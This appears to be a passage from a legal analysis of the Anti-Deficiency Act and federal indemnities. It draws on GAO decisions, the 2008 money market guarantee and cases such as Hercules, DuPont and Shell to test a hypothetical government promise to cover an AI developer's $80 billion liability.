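The Defense Department used the clause in a contract with New York State for support services at the 1980 Winter Olympics in Lake Placid, which the state provided with help from its militia. The department promised to reimburse the state for disability and death benefits arising from the work, up to what remained of the appropriation for the Games when the injury occurred. On February 3, 1980, a car struck and severely injured a militiaman on duty. The state projected that his disability payments would total $182,442.62 over his lifetime.

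GAO's *Reimbursement of State of New York Under Olympic Support Contract* (1982) upheld the clause because it contained both required parts, but it reduced the payment. New York had added up monthly payments running to 2027 and wanted the total at once. GAO told the Army to pay only their present value, the smaller sum that would cover them if invested now. The state also had to agree to refund any money it did not pass on to the militiaman.

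The Army risked violating the Anti-Deficiency Act by waiting too long to obligate money. The clause capped the Army's liability at the balance on the day of the accident, but the Army did not obligate any money until it received the state's revised claim of August 25. In the intervening months, it could have spent the balance on other things and then owed money it no longer had. GAO said the Army should have recorded an estimate as soon as it learned of the injury. Enough money happened to remain, so there was no violation.

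Lake Placid was an easy case because Congress had provided $10 million for the Games that fiscal year, and the claim came to less than 2 percent of that amount. The same clause works very differently when a loss is large compared with the appropriation.

### The same loss in October and in September

Suppose an agency has an annual appropriation of $500 million, all available from October 1, the start of the federal fiscal year, and commits it evenly through the year. The agency has signed an indemnity containing the 1975 clause, and its contractor suffers a covered loss of $300 million.

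| | Loss at the end of October 31 | Loss at the end of September 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed before the loss | $42 million | $492 million |
| Balance available | $458 million | $8 million |
| Payment to the contractor | $300 million | $8 million |
| Loss the contractor must bear | None | $292 million |
| Money left for the program | $158 million for 11 months | Nothing for 6 days |

After the October loss, the contractor is fully compensated, but the agency has only $158 million left for work that would normally cost $458 million. At its usual rate of spending, it would run out of money in late February. It can cut monthly spending by about two-thirds or ask Congress for more money.

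The September loss barely affects the agency, which loses its last six days of spending and receives a new appropriation on October 1 if Congress has passed one. The contractor cannot claim against the new money because the clause fixed the limit on September 24. The contractor recovers less than 3 percent of its loss, even though only the date of the accident has changed.

GAO conceded both problems to the ABA lawyers in 1983 and accepted that the benefit to a contractor could be "illusory." An appropriation with no expiry date would make the September result less severe, because money could carry over from year to year, but the agency's program and the indemnity would still draw on the same balance.

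### Private insurance

An agency can also pay for insurance instead of promising indemnity itself. GAO proposed this for the Australian hurricane experiments. Federal agencies ordinarily cannot use appropriations to buy insurance, because the government's policy is to bear its own risks. GAO reasoned that this policy did not apply, since the insurance would protect Australia. The premium was part of what Australia was charging for its cooperation, and NOAA could pay it as a necessary expense of the project. GAO required that the United States owe only its share of the premiums and that Australia pay the rest.

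Insurance addresses the problem of an unknown amount because the agency pays a known price now and the insurer takes on the uncertain liability. It also protects the contractor better than the 1975 clause can, because payment no longer depends on the agency's balance on the day of the accident.

A suitable policy is hard to find, because insurers set their own limits and exclusions and may refuse to cover the outcome that worries the parties. If insurers would sell the AI developer $1 billion of cover at a tolerable price, an agency might be able to pay for it, but the developer would still bear the other $79 billion of its loss.

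### Why GAO wants Congress to approve first

The 1975 clause satisfies the Anti-Deficiency Act, but GAO advises agencies to get approval from Congress before relying on it for an otherwise open-ended indemnity. In its 1991 advice to the Park Police, GAO called the clause "less than ideal."

Part of GAO's concern is that, after the October loss, most of the money Congress provided for a program goes to a contractor because an official signed a contract, and Congress never considered that trade. GAO also expects the disclaimer to do little to protect Congress from pressure to provide more money. The agency will ask for a supplemental appropriation after an October loss, and an uncompensated contractor or its victims may ask for one after a September loss.

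GAO illustrates the possible cost with an indemnity that the government gave the chemical company Du Pont in 1950. It led to a liability of more than $64 million, plus interest, which the courts settled in the early 1990s. That agreement had legal authorization, so it is weak evidence of what a fund-limited clause would cost. It is better evidence that a liability can take too long to appear for anyone to budget for it when the agreement is made.

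GAO's advice seems right for a risk that could consume a large part of an appropriation, but stricter than necessary for one the size of the Lake Placid claim. An agency can ignore the advice without violating the Act if the clause is properly written. Whether it does makes little practical difference to the AI developer, because an ordinary agency's remaining balance could not come close to covering $80 billion.

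### The 2008 guarantee of money market funds

The Treasury made a far larger limited promise during the financial crisis, using a standing fund instead of an annual appropriation. Money market funds invest in short-term debt and try to keep their shares worth $1, so investors treat them almost like bank accounts. On September 16, 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, a fund that held Lehman's debt fell to 97 cents a share. Investors rushed to withdraw from similar funds, which could not easily sell assets to meet the withdrawals.

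On September 19 the U.S. Treasury Department offered to insure investors' holdings for a year in eligible money market funds that paid a fee (*Treasury Announces Guaranty Program for Money Market Funds*). The money would come from the roughly $50 billion in the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress created in the Gold Reserve Act of 1934. The Treasury had nothing else to use, according to Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt (2018) in *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response*. All three were senior government lawyers during the crisis, Hoyt as the Treasury's general counsel.

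The Gold Reserve Act lets the Treasury Secretary, with the President's approval, "deal in gold, foreign exchange, and other instruments of credit and securities." These dealings must fit the commitments that the United States has made, as a member of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), to help keep exchange rates orderly and stable. President Bush approved the use of up to $50 billion (Bush 2008, *Memorandum on Use of the Department of the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund*). Ten days later he replaced this with an approval that gave no dollar figure of its own and referred to terms in a Treasury memorandum (Bush 2008, *Memorandum on Use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund*).

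The guarantee covered what investors held on September 19. If a fund's shares fell below 99.5 cents and the fund did not promptly repair the shortfall, it would have to liquidate, and the Treasury would bring investors up to $1 for each covered share. At the start, 1,486 funds took part, with assets of more than $3.2 trillion. The Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress had created to monitor the bank rescue, reported in *Guarantees and Contingent Payments in TARP and Related Programs* (2009) that the agreements capped total payments at whatever the Exchange Stabilization Fund held on the day a guaranteed fund failed. If that was too little, investors would share it proportionally.

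This is much like the 1975 clause, except that the money did not expire each September. The ceiling was still real. If every participating fund had fallen to 97 cents, bringing investors back to $1 would have cost about $97 billion, nearly twice what the Exchange Stabilization Fund held.

Whether the Treasury could lawfully use the money this way is a separate question under the purpose test. The Treasury had traditionally used the Exchange Stabilization Fund to support the dollar and lend to foreign governments. The panel thought this was probably the first time the fund had been used for domestic parties or to run an insurance scheme, and found the legal authority "not immediately apparent." The Treasury answered that the IMF obligations linked exchange rates to the health of the global financial system, which the run was damaging. It also argued that the guarantee counted as dealing in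 an instrument of credit. It had prepared a fuller legal analysis but did not give it to the panel, despite requests.

Alvarez and colleagues argue that the decision was well within the Secretary's discretion, because forced sales by the funds would have weakened the economy and the dollar. The economic link is plausible, but as the panel noticed, the same reasoning could justify spending the money on other domestic problems with some effect abroad. The Treasury's former general counsel is also not a neutral judge of the question.

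Congress responded within two weeks, in the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of October 3, 2008. The act let the existing guarantee continue and required the Treasury Secretary to reimburse the Exchange Stabilization Fund for any money the guarantee used. The Treasury later described its authority to replenish the fund as "in effect a permanent, indefinite appropriation," since it could borrow whatever it needed. The reimbursement requirement therefore made the guarantee much safer for investors. The act also prohibited the Secretary from using the fund for future guaranty programs for the money market industry, a ban that appears in the U.S. Code section *Exchange Stabilization Fund reimbursement*.

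The ban did not cover every kind of support. In November 2008 the Treasury agreed to use the Exchange Stabilization Fund to buy the remaining assets of one troubled money market fund, and it paid $3.6 billion for them in January 2009. The Congressional Oversight Panel questioned the legal basis for the purchase too, given the ban Congress had just enacted.

The guarantee ended in September 2009, having collected $1.2 billion in fees and paid no claims. An agency hoping to protect an AI developer might look for a standing fund of its own, but the fund's purposes would have to cover the promise, and even $50 billion would fall short of the $80 billion loss. A guarantee can stop a run because investors who trust it have no reason to withdraw, so it may never cost anything. The agency could not expect the same result, because a promise to compensate victims does nothing to prevent an AI model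 from harming them.

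## What happens when an agency has promised too much

If the agency ignores these limited alternatives and sends the AI developer the unlimited letter, the official who signed it has broken the law, but the developer stands to lose far more. Courts have refused to find an indemnity even for a company that the government forced to do the work. The two wartime contractors discussed below that recovered their losses each had a statute to support their claims.

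### Agent Orange and unwritten promises

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hercules, Inc. et al. v. United States* (1996). Between 1964 and 1968 the government ordered Agent Orange, a herbicide, from several chemical companies so that the military could destroy crops and hiding places in Southeast Asia. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President require companies to put defense orders first, and it threatened one supplier, Thompson, with civil and criminal fines. The military set the formula and told suppliers to mark the drums with a three-inch orange band and nothing else that would identify the contents.

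In the late 1970s, veterans began to sue nine manufacturers over illnesses they blamed on dioxin, a toxic byproduct in the herbicide. The manufacturers settled for $180 million in May 1984, hours before the trial. Hercules paid about $18.8 million of this and Thompson about $3.1 million, and the two companies together had spent more than $9 million on their defense.

The manufacturers of Agent Orange could probably have won the class action they settled in 1984. Courts later used the "government contractor defense" to reject the claims of nearly 300 people who had left the class. This defense protects a company that followed the government's specifications and warned officials of any dangers the government did not know about. Settling was still reasonable at the time, because the Supreme Court did not recognize the defense until 1988 and the two trial judges who considered it in the Agent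 Orange litigation had disagreed.

Hercules and Thompson sought reimbursement from the government under tort law, lost, and then tried contract law. Their contracts contained no written indemnity, and the Claims Court could enforce an unwritten one only if it was "implied in fact," meaning that the parties had actually reached a tacit agreement. The court had no power to impose an agreement on grounds of fairness, so the companies had to prove what the two sides had understood in the 1960s.

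Both companies argued that the government had given an implied warranty of its specifications. They relied on *United States v. Spearin* (1918), in which a contractor was building a dry dock to government plans when a sewer he had moved, as the plans required, broke and flooded the site. The Supreme Court had held that the contractor was not responsible for defects in the plans. In *Hercules*, it read that warranty narrowly: the government promises that a contractor who follows the specifications will be able to do the job, but not that it will cover lawsuits that other people bring afterwards.

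Thompson also claimed an implied indemnity, a claim Hercules had expressly told the Claims Court it was not making. Thompson said that the government had compelled production, dictated the specifications, known more than the company about the hazards and, to some extent, seized its processing facilities. It argued that, on those facts, the parties must have understood that the government would cover the company's losses to third parties.

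Six justices rejected both theories. On the indemnity claim, they reasoned that the contracting officer presumably knew the Anti-Deficiency Act prohibited an open-ended indemnity, which was "strong evidence" that the officer had not given one. The majority added that Congress had passed detailed statutes allowing indemnities for certain contractors, including some in defense and nuclear power, and that these statutes would serve no purpose if a court could infer an indemnity from the circumstances of a contract. Thompson also cited a section of the Defense Production Act that shields companies from liability for obeying an order. The Court replied that this section gives a company a defense against lawsuits but does not require the government to reimburse a company that pays anyway.

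Justice Breyer, joined by Justice O'Connor, would have sent the case back so the companies could try to prove their facts. He noted that the defense indemnity regulations the majority relied on had been silent or much vaguer in 1964. He also argued that the implied promise did not have to be unlimited. If Thompson had known what the government knew, it would have wanted insurance and charged enough to buy it. A court could therefore infer a promise capped at what a private insurer would have covered, like the indemnity for ship trials that the Comptroller General approved in 1943. The government would spend roughly what it saved in premiums by insuring the risk itself.

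The majority answered in a footnote that the Act applies to capped indemnities too and bars any not covered by an appropriation. This is right, but it doesn't fully answer Breyer's argument, because he thought a capped promise would in effect fit within the appropriation. The weaker part of his argument is the comparison with premiums, which holds only on average over many contracts. On a single contract, an agency saves one premium but may owe the entire insured loss.

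*Hercules* decided that the circumstances of these contracts did not create an implied indemnity, even though the government had compelled the work. It did not decide whether a written indemnity would have been enforceable, since neither company claimed to have one. But the majority quoted Justice Brandeis, who wrote in 1921 that limits on the power to bind the United States apply as much to implied contracts as to "those expressly made." The AI developer has a signed letter, so it would not need to prove what the official intended, but it would still face the problem that the official had no power to make the promise.

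### DuPont's written indemnity

In November 1940 the government hired the chemical company DuPont to build and run a plant at Morgantown, West Virginia, to make chemicals for munitions. The government would own the plant and pay DuPont's costs plus a fixed fee. It also promised to hold DuPont harmless against any loss, expense or damage "of any kind whatsoever" from the work. The only exception was for losses caused by senior managers personally failing to act in good faith or with their usual care. This agreement was separate from the 1950 DuPont indemnity that led to the $64 million liability.

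In 1984, the Environmental Protection Agency told DuPont it proposed to list the site for cleanup under the Superfund law, which makes companies pay for old pollution. DuPont spent about $1.3 million on lawyers and consultants and asked the government to reimburse it.

In *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company, Inc. v. United States* (2002), a Court of Federal Claims judge agreed that the clause covered these costs. He thought it reasonable to assume that both the contracting officer and DuPont had believed the government was taking on virtually every risk. He still held the clause "void and unenforceable" because it was open-ended and no statute authorized it. A 1940 law had let the government use contracts that paid costs plus a fixed fee, but the judge did not accept that it also permitted unlimited indemnities.

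DuPont won on appeal by arguing that the Contract Settlement Act of 1944 had authorized its indemnity. The Federal Circuit noted in *E.I. Du Pont de Nemours and Company, Inc. v. United States* (2004) that the enforceability of an express open-ended indemnity "had not previously been decided," and it did not decide the question either. DuPont had not challenged the trial judge's general reading of the Anti-Deficiency Act, and the appeals court said only that it did "not question" his reasoning.

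Congress passed the Contract Settlement Act of 1944 so that agencies could quickly settle claims under terminated war contracts. The Act let agencies make and amend contracts "notwithstanding any provisions of law" outside the Act, and the government conceded that this power could override the Anti-Deficiency Act. The War Department's 1940 promise to indemnify DuPont came too early to benefit from this power. But in 1946 the department and DuPont signed an agreement that ended the contract and kept its "covenants of indemnity" in force. The Federal Circuit held that this agreement ratified the old promise at a time when the department had the power to do so. The court also cited a section of the Act directing agencies not to take advantage of formal or technical defects in war contracts.

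DuPont was lucky in its evidence as well as in the statute that applied. Neither side could find a copy of the 1946 agreement, and the company won only because the trial judge accepted other evidence of the agreement's terms.

The AI developer would have little hope, even though its lawyer could fairly say that the Federal Circuit's remark about the trial judge's reasoning was not a ruling. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) lists seven decisions in which courts relied on the Act to refuse to find an implied indemnity or to reject an express one. It also cites older Supreme Court rulings on other contracts, including a 1926 case in which a landlord's trustees could not collect rent from the Treasury because the leases violated the Act.

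DuPont's victory shows that Congress can make a void indemnity enforceable years later, if it gives an agency power to confirm the promise and the agency uses it. The 1944 statute dealt with war contracts, so the AI developer would need Congress to pass a similar statute after the catastrophe.

### Shell and the aviation fuel contracts

The oil companies in the Shell case had a much weaker clause than DuPont's but recovered far more money. In 1942 and 1943, Shell, Union Oil and the predecessors of Atlantic Richfield and Texaco agreed to make high-octane aviation fuel for the government. The government could seize existing refineries, but it could not make companies build new ones. Army and Navy contracts depended on annual appropriations, so they could last only a year, which was too short to justify building a refinery. The government therefore bought the fuel through the Defense Supplies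 Corporation, a company it owned, mostly on three-year contracts. The prices were meant to yield a profit of 6 to 7 percent.

Each contract had a section headed "Taxes," in which the buyer agreed to pay "any new or additional taxes, fees, or charges" that a law imposed on the seller because of the fuel. Making the fuel produced large amounts of acid waste, and the companies paid a former Shell engineer, Eli McColl, to dump it on his land in Fullerton, California. Decades later the waste began oozing to the surface. After the companies had to pay for most of the cleanup, they argued that these costs were "charges."

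The first judge to hear the contract case ruled for the oil companies, but the Federal Circuit set the decision aside because his wife owned shares in the parent of two of them. A second judge ruled for the government in *Shell Oil Company v. The United States* (Court of Federal Claims, 2013), when about $92.5 million was at stake. He held that "charges" meant something like taxes, that the companies had settled all their claims in the 1940s and that, in any case, the Anti-Deficiency Act barred the indemnity.

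The dispute over the Anti-Deficiency Act depended on the wording of wartime orders. The First War Powers Act of December 1941, the predecessor of the present defense indemnity law, allowed the President to let agencies make contracts without regard to the usual contracting laws. Both sides agreed that those laws included the Anti-Deficiency Act, but they disagreed about whether President Roosevelt had given that power to the corporation that bought the fuel.

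The President had used the power openly in Executive Order 9001, but the order let agencies make contracts only "within the limits of the amounts appropriated therefor." The trial judge held that this phrase restored the restriction that Congress had allowed the President to lift. The companies also relied on Executive Order 9024, which created the War Production Board and let its chairman set policies for war purchasing. In a February 1942 letter, the chairman let the corporation decide "the other terms and the form" of the fuel contracts. The trial judge called it "a long jump" from this general language to a power to set aside federal spending law.

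In *Shell Oil Company v. US* (2014), the Federal Circuit voted two to one to reverse the trial judge on all three grounds. Roosevelt had issued Executive Order 9024 under his authority from the "statutes of the United States." The majority reasoned that these included the First War Powers Act, so the order "impliedly" gave the board power to bypass the Anti-Deficiency Act, and the chairman's letter passed this power to the corporation. The third judge dissented because he thought the clause covered only taxes and similar items, and he did not decide the Anti-Deficiency Act question. The Federal Circuit later upheld an award of about $100 million, according to the law firm Bracewell's *Third Time is a Charm*.

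The trial judge had the better argument about the text. Executive orders routinely open with a reference to the statutes of the United States, and it is odd to read into that reference a power that Roosevelt had explicitly limited three weeks earlier. But the majority's result fits the purpose of the 1941 law, which plainly let the President authorize contracts of this kind.

The companies had also argued that the Act did not apply to the corporation because it was funded mainly by borrowing and its own earnings and received no annual appropriations. The Federal Circuit refused to consider this argument because the companies had not raised it in the trial court. The court therefore did not decide in *Shell* whether a government corporation funded this way could give an unlimited indemnity.

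### What an emergency changes

The decisions give an official who signs the AI developer's letter in a crisis some reason to expect leniency from a court later, but only where Congress had already acted. In *Shell* the Federal Circuit read an unclear chain of delegation generously, and in *DuPont* it allowed an agency to confirm an earlier promise. Both rulings began from a statute that let agencies set aside ordinary contracting law. Thompson lost its case. It had been under a wartime order and the threat of fines, but no statute gave it an indemnity.

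Assurances from senior government lawyers may not help either. In August 1942 the War Department asked Attorney General Francis Biddle whether it could indemnify a dredging contractor against the loss of its equipment to enemy action and against certain claims by its workers. Biddle said it could, and the oil companies cited his opinion as proof that wartime agencies could grant indemnities. The trial judge replied that Biddle had not mentioned the Anti-Deficiency Act and that the dredging indemnity was much narrower. In the 1987 *Johns-Manville* opinion, another judge had accepted that wartime officials may honestly have "misunderstood or ignored" the limits on their powers, but he thought their good faith could not make an unlawful indemnity valid.

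A company may be in a stronger position if the government takes its property than if the government makes it a promise. The oil companies in *Shell* cited a 1931 Supreme Court decision about a paper company that lost its water supply when the government requisitioned electric power during World War I. When the government later argued that Congress had not authorized the requisition, the Court answered, "The doubt is rather late." The trial judge in *Shell* distinguished that case because it concerned the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation for property that the government takes. If the government seized a developer's model, the developer could demand payment for the model, but it is much less clear that the payment would include the $80 billion the developer owed to victims. Thompson had raised a Fifth Amendment claim over Agent Orange but dropped it before the trial court ruled.

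### Clicking "I agree"

Most unlawful indemnities are less dramatic than these. In 2011 the Commerce Department asked OLC about employees who had accepted websites' terms of service. One employee, who was building a picture library for an agency's publications, had downloaded free images from at least three sites and ticked a box to accept the terms each time. An employee of another agency in the department had opened an account with a live video service, and one of that agency's offices then paid for it by government purchase card for two years. In both cases the terms required the user to indemnify the company, with no cap on the amount.

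OLC declined to say whether these two employees had violated the Act, but it gave general guidance based on their situations. Ticking a box is normally enough to accept a contract, even if the user never reads it. Using a site can also be enough if it gives reasonable notice of its terms. The important difference was that the second employee held a purchase card, and so had authority to make contracts for the government, while the first had no such authority.

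Only an employee with authority to contract for the government can create an obligation on its behalf. A purchase cardholder, who has that authority, therefore violates the Act by accepting an unlimited indemnity, while an employee without it who accepts the same terms does not.

A superior cannot fix the problem by approving the agreement afterwards, because the approval would probably violate the Act too. A limit on the employee's authority does not necessarily help either. If a contracting officer may commit only $10,000, an indemnity the officer accepts is in effect capped at $10,000, but the loss might occur in a later year for which Congress has not yet provided money. OLC told the department to renegotiate the terms that violated the Act or close the accounts.

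The company cannot enforce the indemnity, but it might recover something. OLC noted that the government can sometimes pay the reasonable value of a benefit it received under a defective contract, a remedy called *quantum meruit*. A photo site might receive the value of its photos, though probably nothing if it offered them free to everyone. OLC was right to say only that the government "arguably" could have to pay, because in 1921 the Supreme Court refused to award a dredging contractor the fair value of its work when the government had not agreed to pay it. At best, the AI developer could use this remedy to collect an unpaid bill for the use of its model, but not to cover what it owed the victims.

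In 2013 the government addressed the problem by adding a standard clause to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, then numbered 52.232-39, for purchases that come with a vendor's license agreement or terms of service. If those terms include an indemnity that would violate the Anti-Deficiency Act, the clause makes the indemnity unenforceable, strikes it from the agreement and provides that the government has not agreed to it, even if an employee clicks "I agree." It also keeps the employee from violating the Act by accepting the terms. The clause does not apply to an indemnity that a statute expressly authorizes and agency rules specifically allow. The government began a general rewrite of the regulation in 2025, so the clause's number and wording in a particular contract depend on the version the agency used.

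If an AI vendor's standard terms require customers to cover its losses from their use of a model, a federal agency can therefore buy the service without taking on that duty. The clause does not affect an indemnity that runs the other way, such as a vendor's promise to defend its customers against copyright claims. A vendor that wants the government to indemnify it has to ask openly, and the contracting officer will then have to say that the law does not allow it.

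### What the official risks

An agency head must report a violation immediately to the President and Congress, with all the relevant facts and a description of the agency's response. Since December 2004 the agency has also had to send a copy to the Comptroller General. The AI letter would require the agency head to report his or her own violation.

OLC found reports of indemnity clauses in GAO's compilations for five fiscal years between 2005 and 2011. Those reports cannot show how many such clauses agencies signed and never noticed.

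An official who violates the Act faces discipline, which can include suspension without pay or dismissal, whether or not the violation was deliberate. A knowing and willful violation is a crime, for which the Act sets a maximum of two years in prison and a $5,000 fine. The Justice Department is not publicly known to have prosecuted anyone for it. An official who signed the letter after being warned that it was illegal would be an unusually good candidate for prosecution, but a written legal opinion in favor of signing would make willfulness very hard to prove. The ordinary time limit for federal crimes is five years, so a later administration could bring charges unless the President had issued a pardon.

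### Who could stop an administration that signed anyway

These penalties work best when an official acts against the wishes of the White House. The offices that would normally object to the letter, including OLC and OMB, answer to the President, so they may not object if the President wants the agency to sign it.

GAO could issue a decision that the letter was illegal, but it cannot cancel the letter, and its decision may achieve little without the executive's cooperation. In May 2025, for example, GAO found that the Transportation Department had unlawfully withheld money for electric-vehicle chargers, and the administration rejected the finding. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 allows the Comptroller General to sue for the release of money that an agency illegally refuses to spend, but the Anti-Deficiency Act provides no similar right to sue when an agency promises too much. The President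 nominates each Comptroller General, subject to the Senate's approval, and Gene Dodaro's fifteen-year term ended in December 2025.

A court would be unlikely to hear a challenge at the time the official signed the letter, because the developer would have no reason to object and anyone else would struggle to show an injury. Congress could pass a law canceling the promise, but the President could veto it. Congress has more power when a claim falls due, because it can block payment by declining to appropriate the money.

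If the developer sued, an administration might try to avoid asking Congress for the money by having the Justice Department offer to settle. The Judgment Fund, the standing appropriation that pays most court judgments against the United States, also pays many settlements. The department is supposed to base settlements on the government's risk of losing, which would be small here. But it is hard to identify anyone who could go to court to stop an overgenerous settlement, so a settlement is probably the developer's best chance of being paid without a new statute.

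A developer could not rely on the government to honor such a promise, because it cannot know who will be in office when the victims sue. The Justice Department invoked the Anti-Deficiency Act against DuPont and Shell some sixty to seventy years after the government had signed their contracts, arguing that its wartime promises were void. The government may also resist paying when Congress has authorized an indemnity. The U.S. government's *Cotter Cert Petition* (2026) asked the Supreme Court to consider whether a nuclear indemnity covers a company that bought the material later and mishandled it.

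## How Congress authorizes an indemnity and funds it

To make the AI developer's letter payable, Congress would have to supply both the authority to make the promise and the money to keep it, neither of which the agency head had. GAO separated the two in a letter of August 1, 1986 (B-197742), which it quotes in its treatise. The chairman of the Senate's Subcommittee on Nuclear Regulation had asked how Congress could fund an indemnity, as his committee was considering changes to the Price-Anderson Act, the nuclear indemnity statute. GAO told him that an indemnity statute should generally contain both the indemnity and a way to fund it. It also warned, "It is impossible to maximize both the assurance of payment and congressional flexibility." Claimants can be certain of payment only if Congress gives up control of the money, either completely or up to a ceiling. If Congress keeps control, the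 indemnity becomes "less than an entitlement."

### Authority to make the promise

The authority to indemnify must come from a statute, not an agency regulation. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2016) illustrates this with a 1920 case in which a railroad argued that the War Department had a practice of paying to transport army officers' privately owned horses. No statute permitted the department to pay this personal expense, so the practice could not bind the government, and a regulation would not have changed that. An agency rule promising to indemnify AI developers would have the same problem.

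Congress has to authorize the indemnity itself, as it has done for contractors that clean up toxic waste sites and for federal employees sued over their work under the tax laws. A large appropriation does not supply that authority, because an unlimited indemnity would exceed the amount appropriated. Even after Congress authorizes an indemnity, the Treasury needs an appropriation before it can pay.

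### Six ways to fund it

Suppose Congress has authorized the agency to indemnify the developer, the catastrophe happened yesterday, and everyone agrees the developer owes $80 billion. The table shows what the developer would have under six ways of funding the indemnity. The amounts for the limited options are invented. The two extremes and several of the options between them come from GAO's letter.

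| How Congress funds the indemnity | What the developer holds the day after the loss |
|---|---|
| Entitlement with a permanent indefinite appropriation | A right to $80 billion, which the Treasury can pay without a new vote |
| Contract authority | A binding contract for $80 billion, but no money until Congress appropriates it or a court enters judgment |
| Authority to borrow up to $20 billion | Access to $20 billion that the agency can raise without a new vote |
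| A revolving fund that has collected $10 billion in fees | Access to $10 billion, and perhaps to later fees |
| A fixed fund of $5 billion | Access to $5 billion, about 6 cents for each dollar owed |
| Payment subject to a later appropriation | A request to Congress |

If Congress creates an entitlement and funds it with a permanent indefinite appropriation, it votes only once, before anyone knows what the indemnity will cost. It can repeal the program for future contracts, but after the catastrophe it gets no chance to weigh $80 billion for the developer against other uses for the money.

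Under contract authority, Congress votes after a loss on a "liquidating appropriation," which pays existing debts without permitting new ones. GAO says Congress has "little practical choice" but to pass it, since a refusal would leave the debt in place and the claimant could probably recover in court. This pressure is much like that of a coercive deficiency, except that Congress, rather than an official acting alone, decided to accept it.

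In August 1986, Zech (1986), who chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explained to the same Senate subcommittee how contract authority would work after a nuclear accident. He said courts would decide under state law what the nuclear companies owed their victims, and the government would have no discretion to pay less. The NRC could not pay the claims with money appropriated for other specific purposes, and spending its unrestricted money would damage its work, so it would ask Congress for a special appropriation.

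The Judgment Fund covers only judgments against the United States, so it could not pay the victims' judgments against the companies. But if the government broke its promise to pay, someone could sue the United States, and the Fund would pay the resulting judgment. Zech knew of no such case under the Price-Anderson Act.

He was less clear about who could bring the second lawsuit. When the senators asked what an accident victim could do if the government defaulted, he mentioned only an appeal to Congress or a constitutional case in the Supreme Court. The most likely explanation is that only the company has a contract with the government. If so, an indemnity for an AI developer would help victims only if the developer, or whoever managed its affairs in bankruptcy, collected the money and passed it on.

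Borrowing authority lets an agency raise money from the Treasury, the public or the Federal Financing Bank (a government lender) and pay its debts with the proceeds. Up to the $20 billion limit, it is faster than contract authority because the agency does not have to wait for Congress. It ranks lower in the table only because of that limit.

The agency also has to repay what it borrows. GAO has recommended borrowing authority only for accounts that can earn enough from outside the government to repay their debts. Otherwise, the agency must borrow again, ask Congress for an appropriation or have the debt forgiven. A program that collected $500 million a year from AI developers would need 40 years to repay $20 billion, even without interest. GAO has sometimes relaxed this advice, as in 1994, when it recommended borrowing authority for the federal aviation insurance program, which might otherwise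 have needed a supplemental appropriation after a loss.

Congress also restricted its own use of both devices in the Congressional Budget Act of 1974, under which new contract and borrowing authority should generally be available only to the extent that an appropriations act provides. This gives the appropriations committees a say before the agency makes the promise, when they can still easily refuse. Congress can waive the rule, but the developer's lawyers would need to check that it had either waived or followed it.

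The amount in a revolving fund depends on when the catastrophe happens. At $500 million a year, the fund would hold $10 billion after 20 years but only $1 billion after two. A fixed fund avoids this problem because Congress provides the money at the start. The Treasury's 2008 guarantee of money market funds similarly relied on a standing fund.

The government may still owe money after an indemnity fund runs out. If the statute promises full compensation and merely names a fund to pay it from, the developer can argue that the government owes the remaining $70 billion or $75 billion. The developer loses that argument if the statute limits the promise to the fund's balance. Congress can therefore set the amount the government owes separately from the amount it has ready to pay, but if the statute is carelessly drafted, a court may have to decide whether a limit applies to both.

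The arrangement in the last row resembles what the State Department considered offering Australia for the hurricane experiments. GAO says that when payment depends entirely on the appropriations process, Congress has complete flexibility and the claimant has no guarantee of payment. The developer might have a strong moral case after the catastrophe, but so would many other people asking Congress for help.

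### Letting a program keep its fees

A revolving fund for AI indemnities would need a law that lets the agency keep and spend the fees it charges. The miscellaneous receipts statute, 31 U.S.C. § 3302(b), requires an official who receives money for the government from any source to deposit it in the Treasury as soon as practicable, without deducting anything for a charge or claim. The money then belongs to the general fund, and nobody can spend it without an appropriation. If the agency charged the AI developer a $100 million annual premium without such a law, the premium would reduce the federal deficit but give the agency no additional money to pay claims.

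The statute supports the Anti-Deficiency Act because an agency that could keep whatever it collected could operate beyond the amount Congress had voted by charging more. GAO calls this augmenting an appropriation, and describes the rule against doing so without authority as "a crucial complement" to the Act.

A program can spend the fees it collects only if Congress authorizes the spending as well as the collection. The Interior Department can spend the recreation fees it collects in national parks without a further appropriation. The Environmental Protection Agency charges manufacturers for checking that vehicles and engines meet its standards, and those fees go into the Environmental Services Special Fund. GAO explains that the agency cannot spend them until Congress appropriates them. If a statute merely created an "AI Catastrophe Indemnity Fund" and paid premiums into it, the fund might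 hold billions of dollars that no official could use to indemnify the developer.

Fees that an agency may keep and spend count as an appropriation, so the ordinary spending laws apply to them. An unlimited indemnity therefore needs a statute that authorizes it, even if it is backed by $10 billion in fees.

The Supreme Court gave Congress wide freedom to design such arrangements in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024). The Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, receives no annual appropriation. Each year its director decides how much money is reasonably necessary and requests it from the Federal Reserve's earnings, up to a cap that rises with inflation. Lenders argued that this violated the Appropriations Clause because Congress had given up its regular control over the money.

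Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that an appropriation is a law that authorizes spending from a specified source of public money for designated purposes. The Constitution does not require Congress to vote every year or set an exact amount. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Gorsuch, thought this test left too little of Congress's power over spending. Under the majority's test, a permanent law can count as an appropriation for an indemnity if it identifies the source of the money and directs officials to use it for indemnity claims.

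The Bureau's funding has a ceiling, so the case did not directly test an appropriation without one. But Congress has long passed uncapped appropriations. It created the Judgment Fund in 1956 with a limit of $100,000 per judgment and removed the limit in 1977. A court would probably be reluctant to accept a challenge to an uncapped appropriation for AI indemnities, because the same challenge would call the Judgment Fund into question.

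### When Congress promises and does not pay

In 2010 Congress made an uncapped promise and provided no money for it. The dispute that followed reached the Supreme Court in *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020). The Affordable Care Act had created online markets in which health insurers had to accept every applicant and could not charge sick people more. Insurers had little reliable data on what these new customers would cost. To persuade them to take part, Congress agreed to share their losses and profits for the first three years, 2014 to 2016, in a program called Risk Corridors.

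The program compared each plan's actual results with its expected results. A plan absorbed the first 3 percentage points of any unexpected loss, and the government covered half of the next 5 points and 80 percent of everything beyond that. If a plan did 10 points worse than expected, the government owed it 4.1 points. Profitable plans owed the government money under the same formula. The statute used the words "shall pay" for both the government's payments and the plans'.

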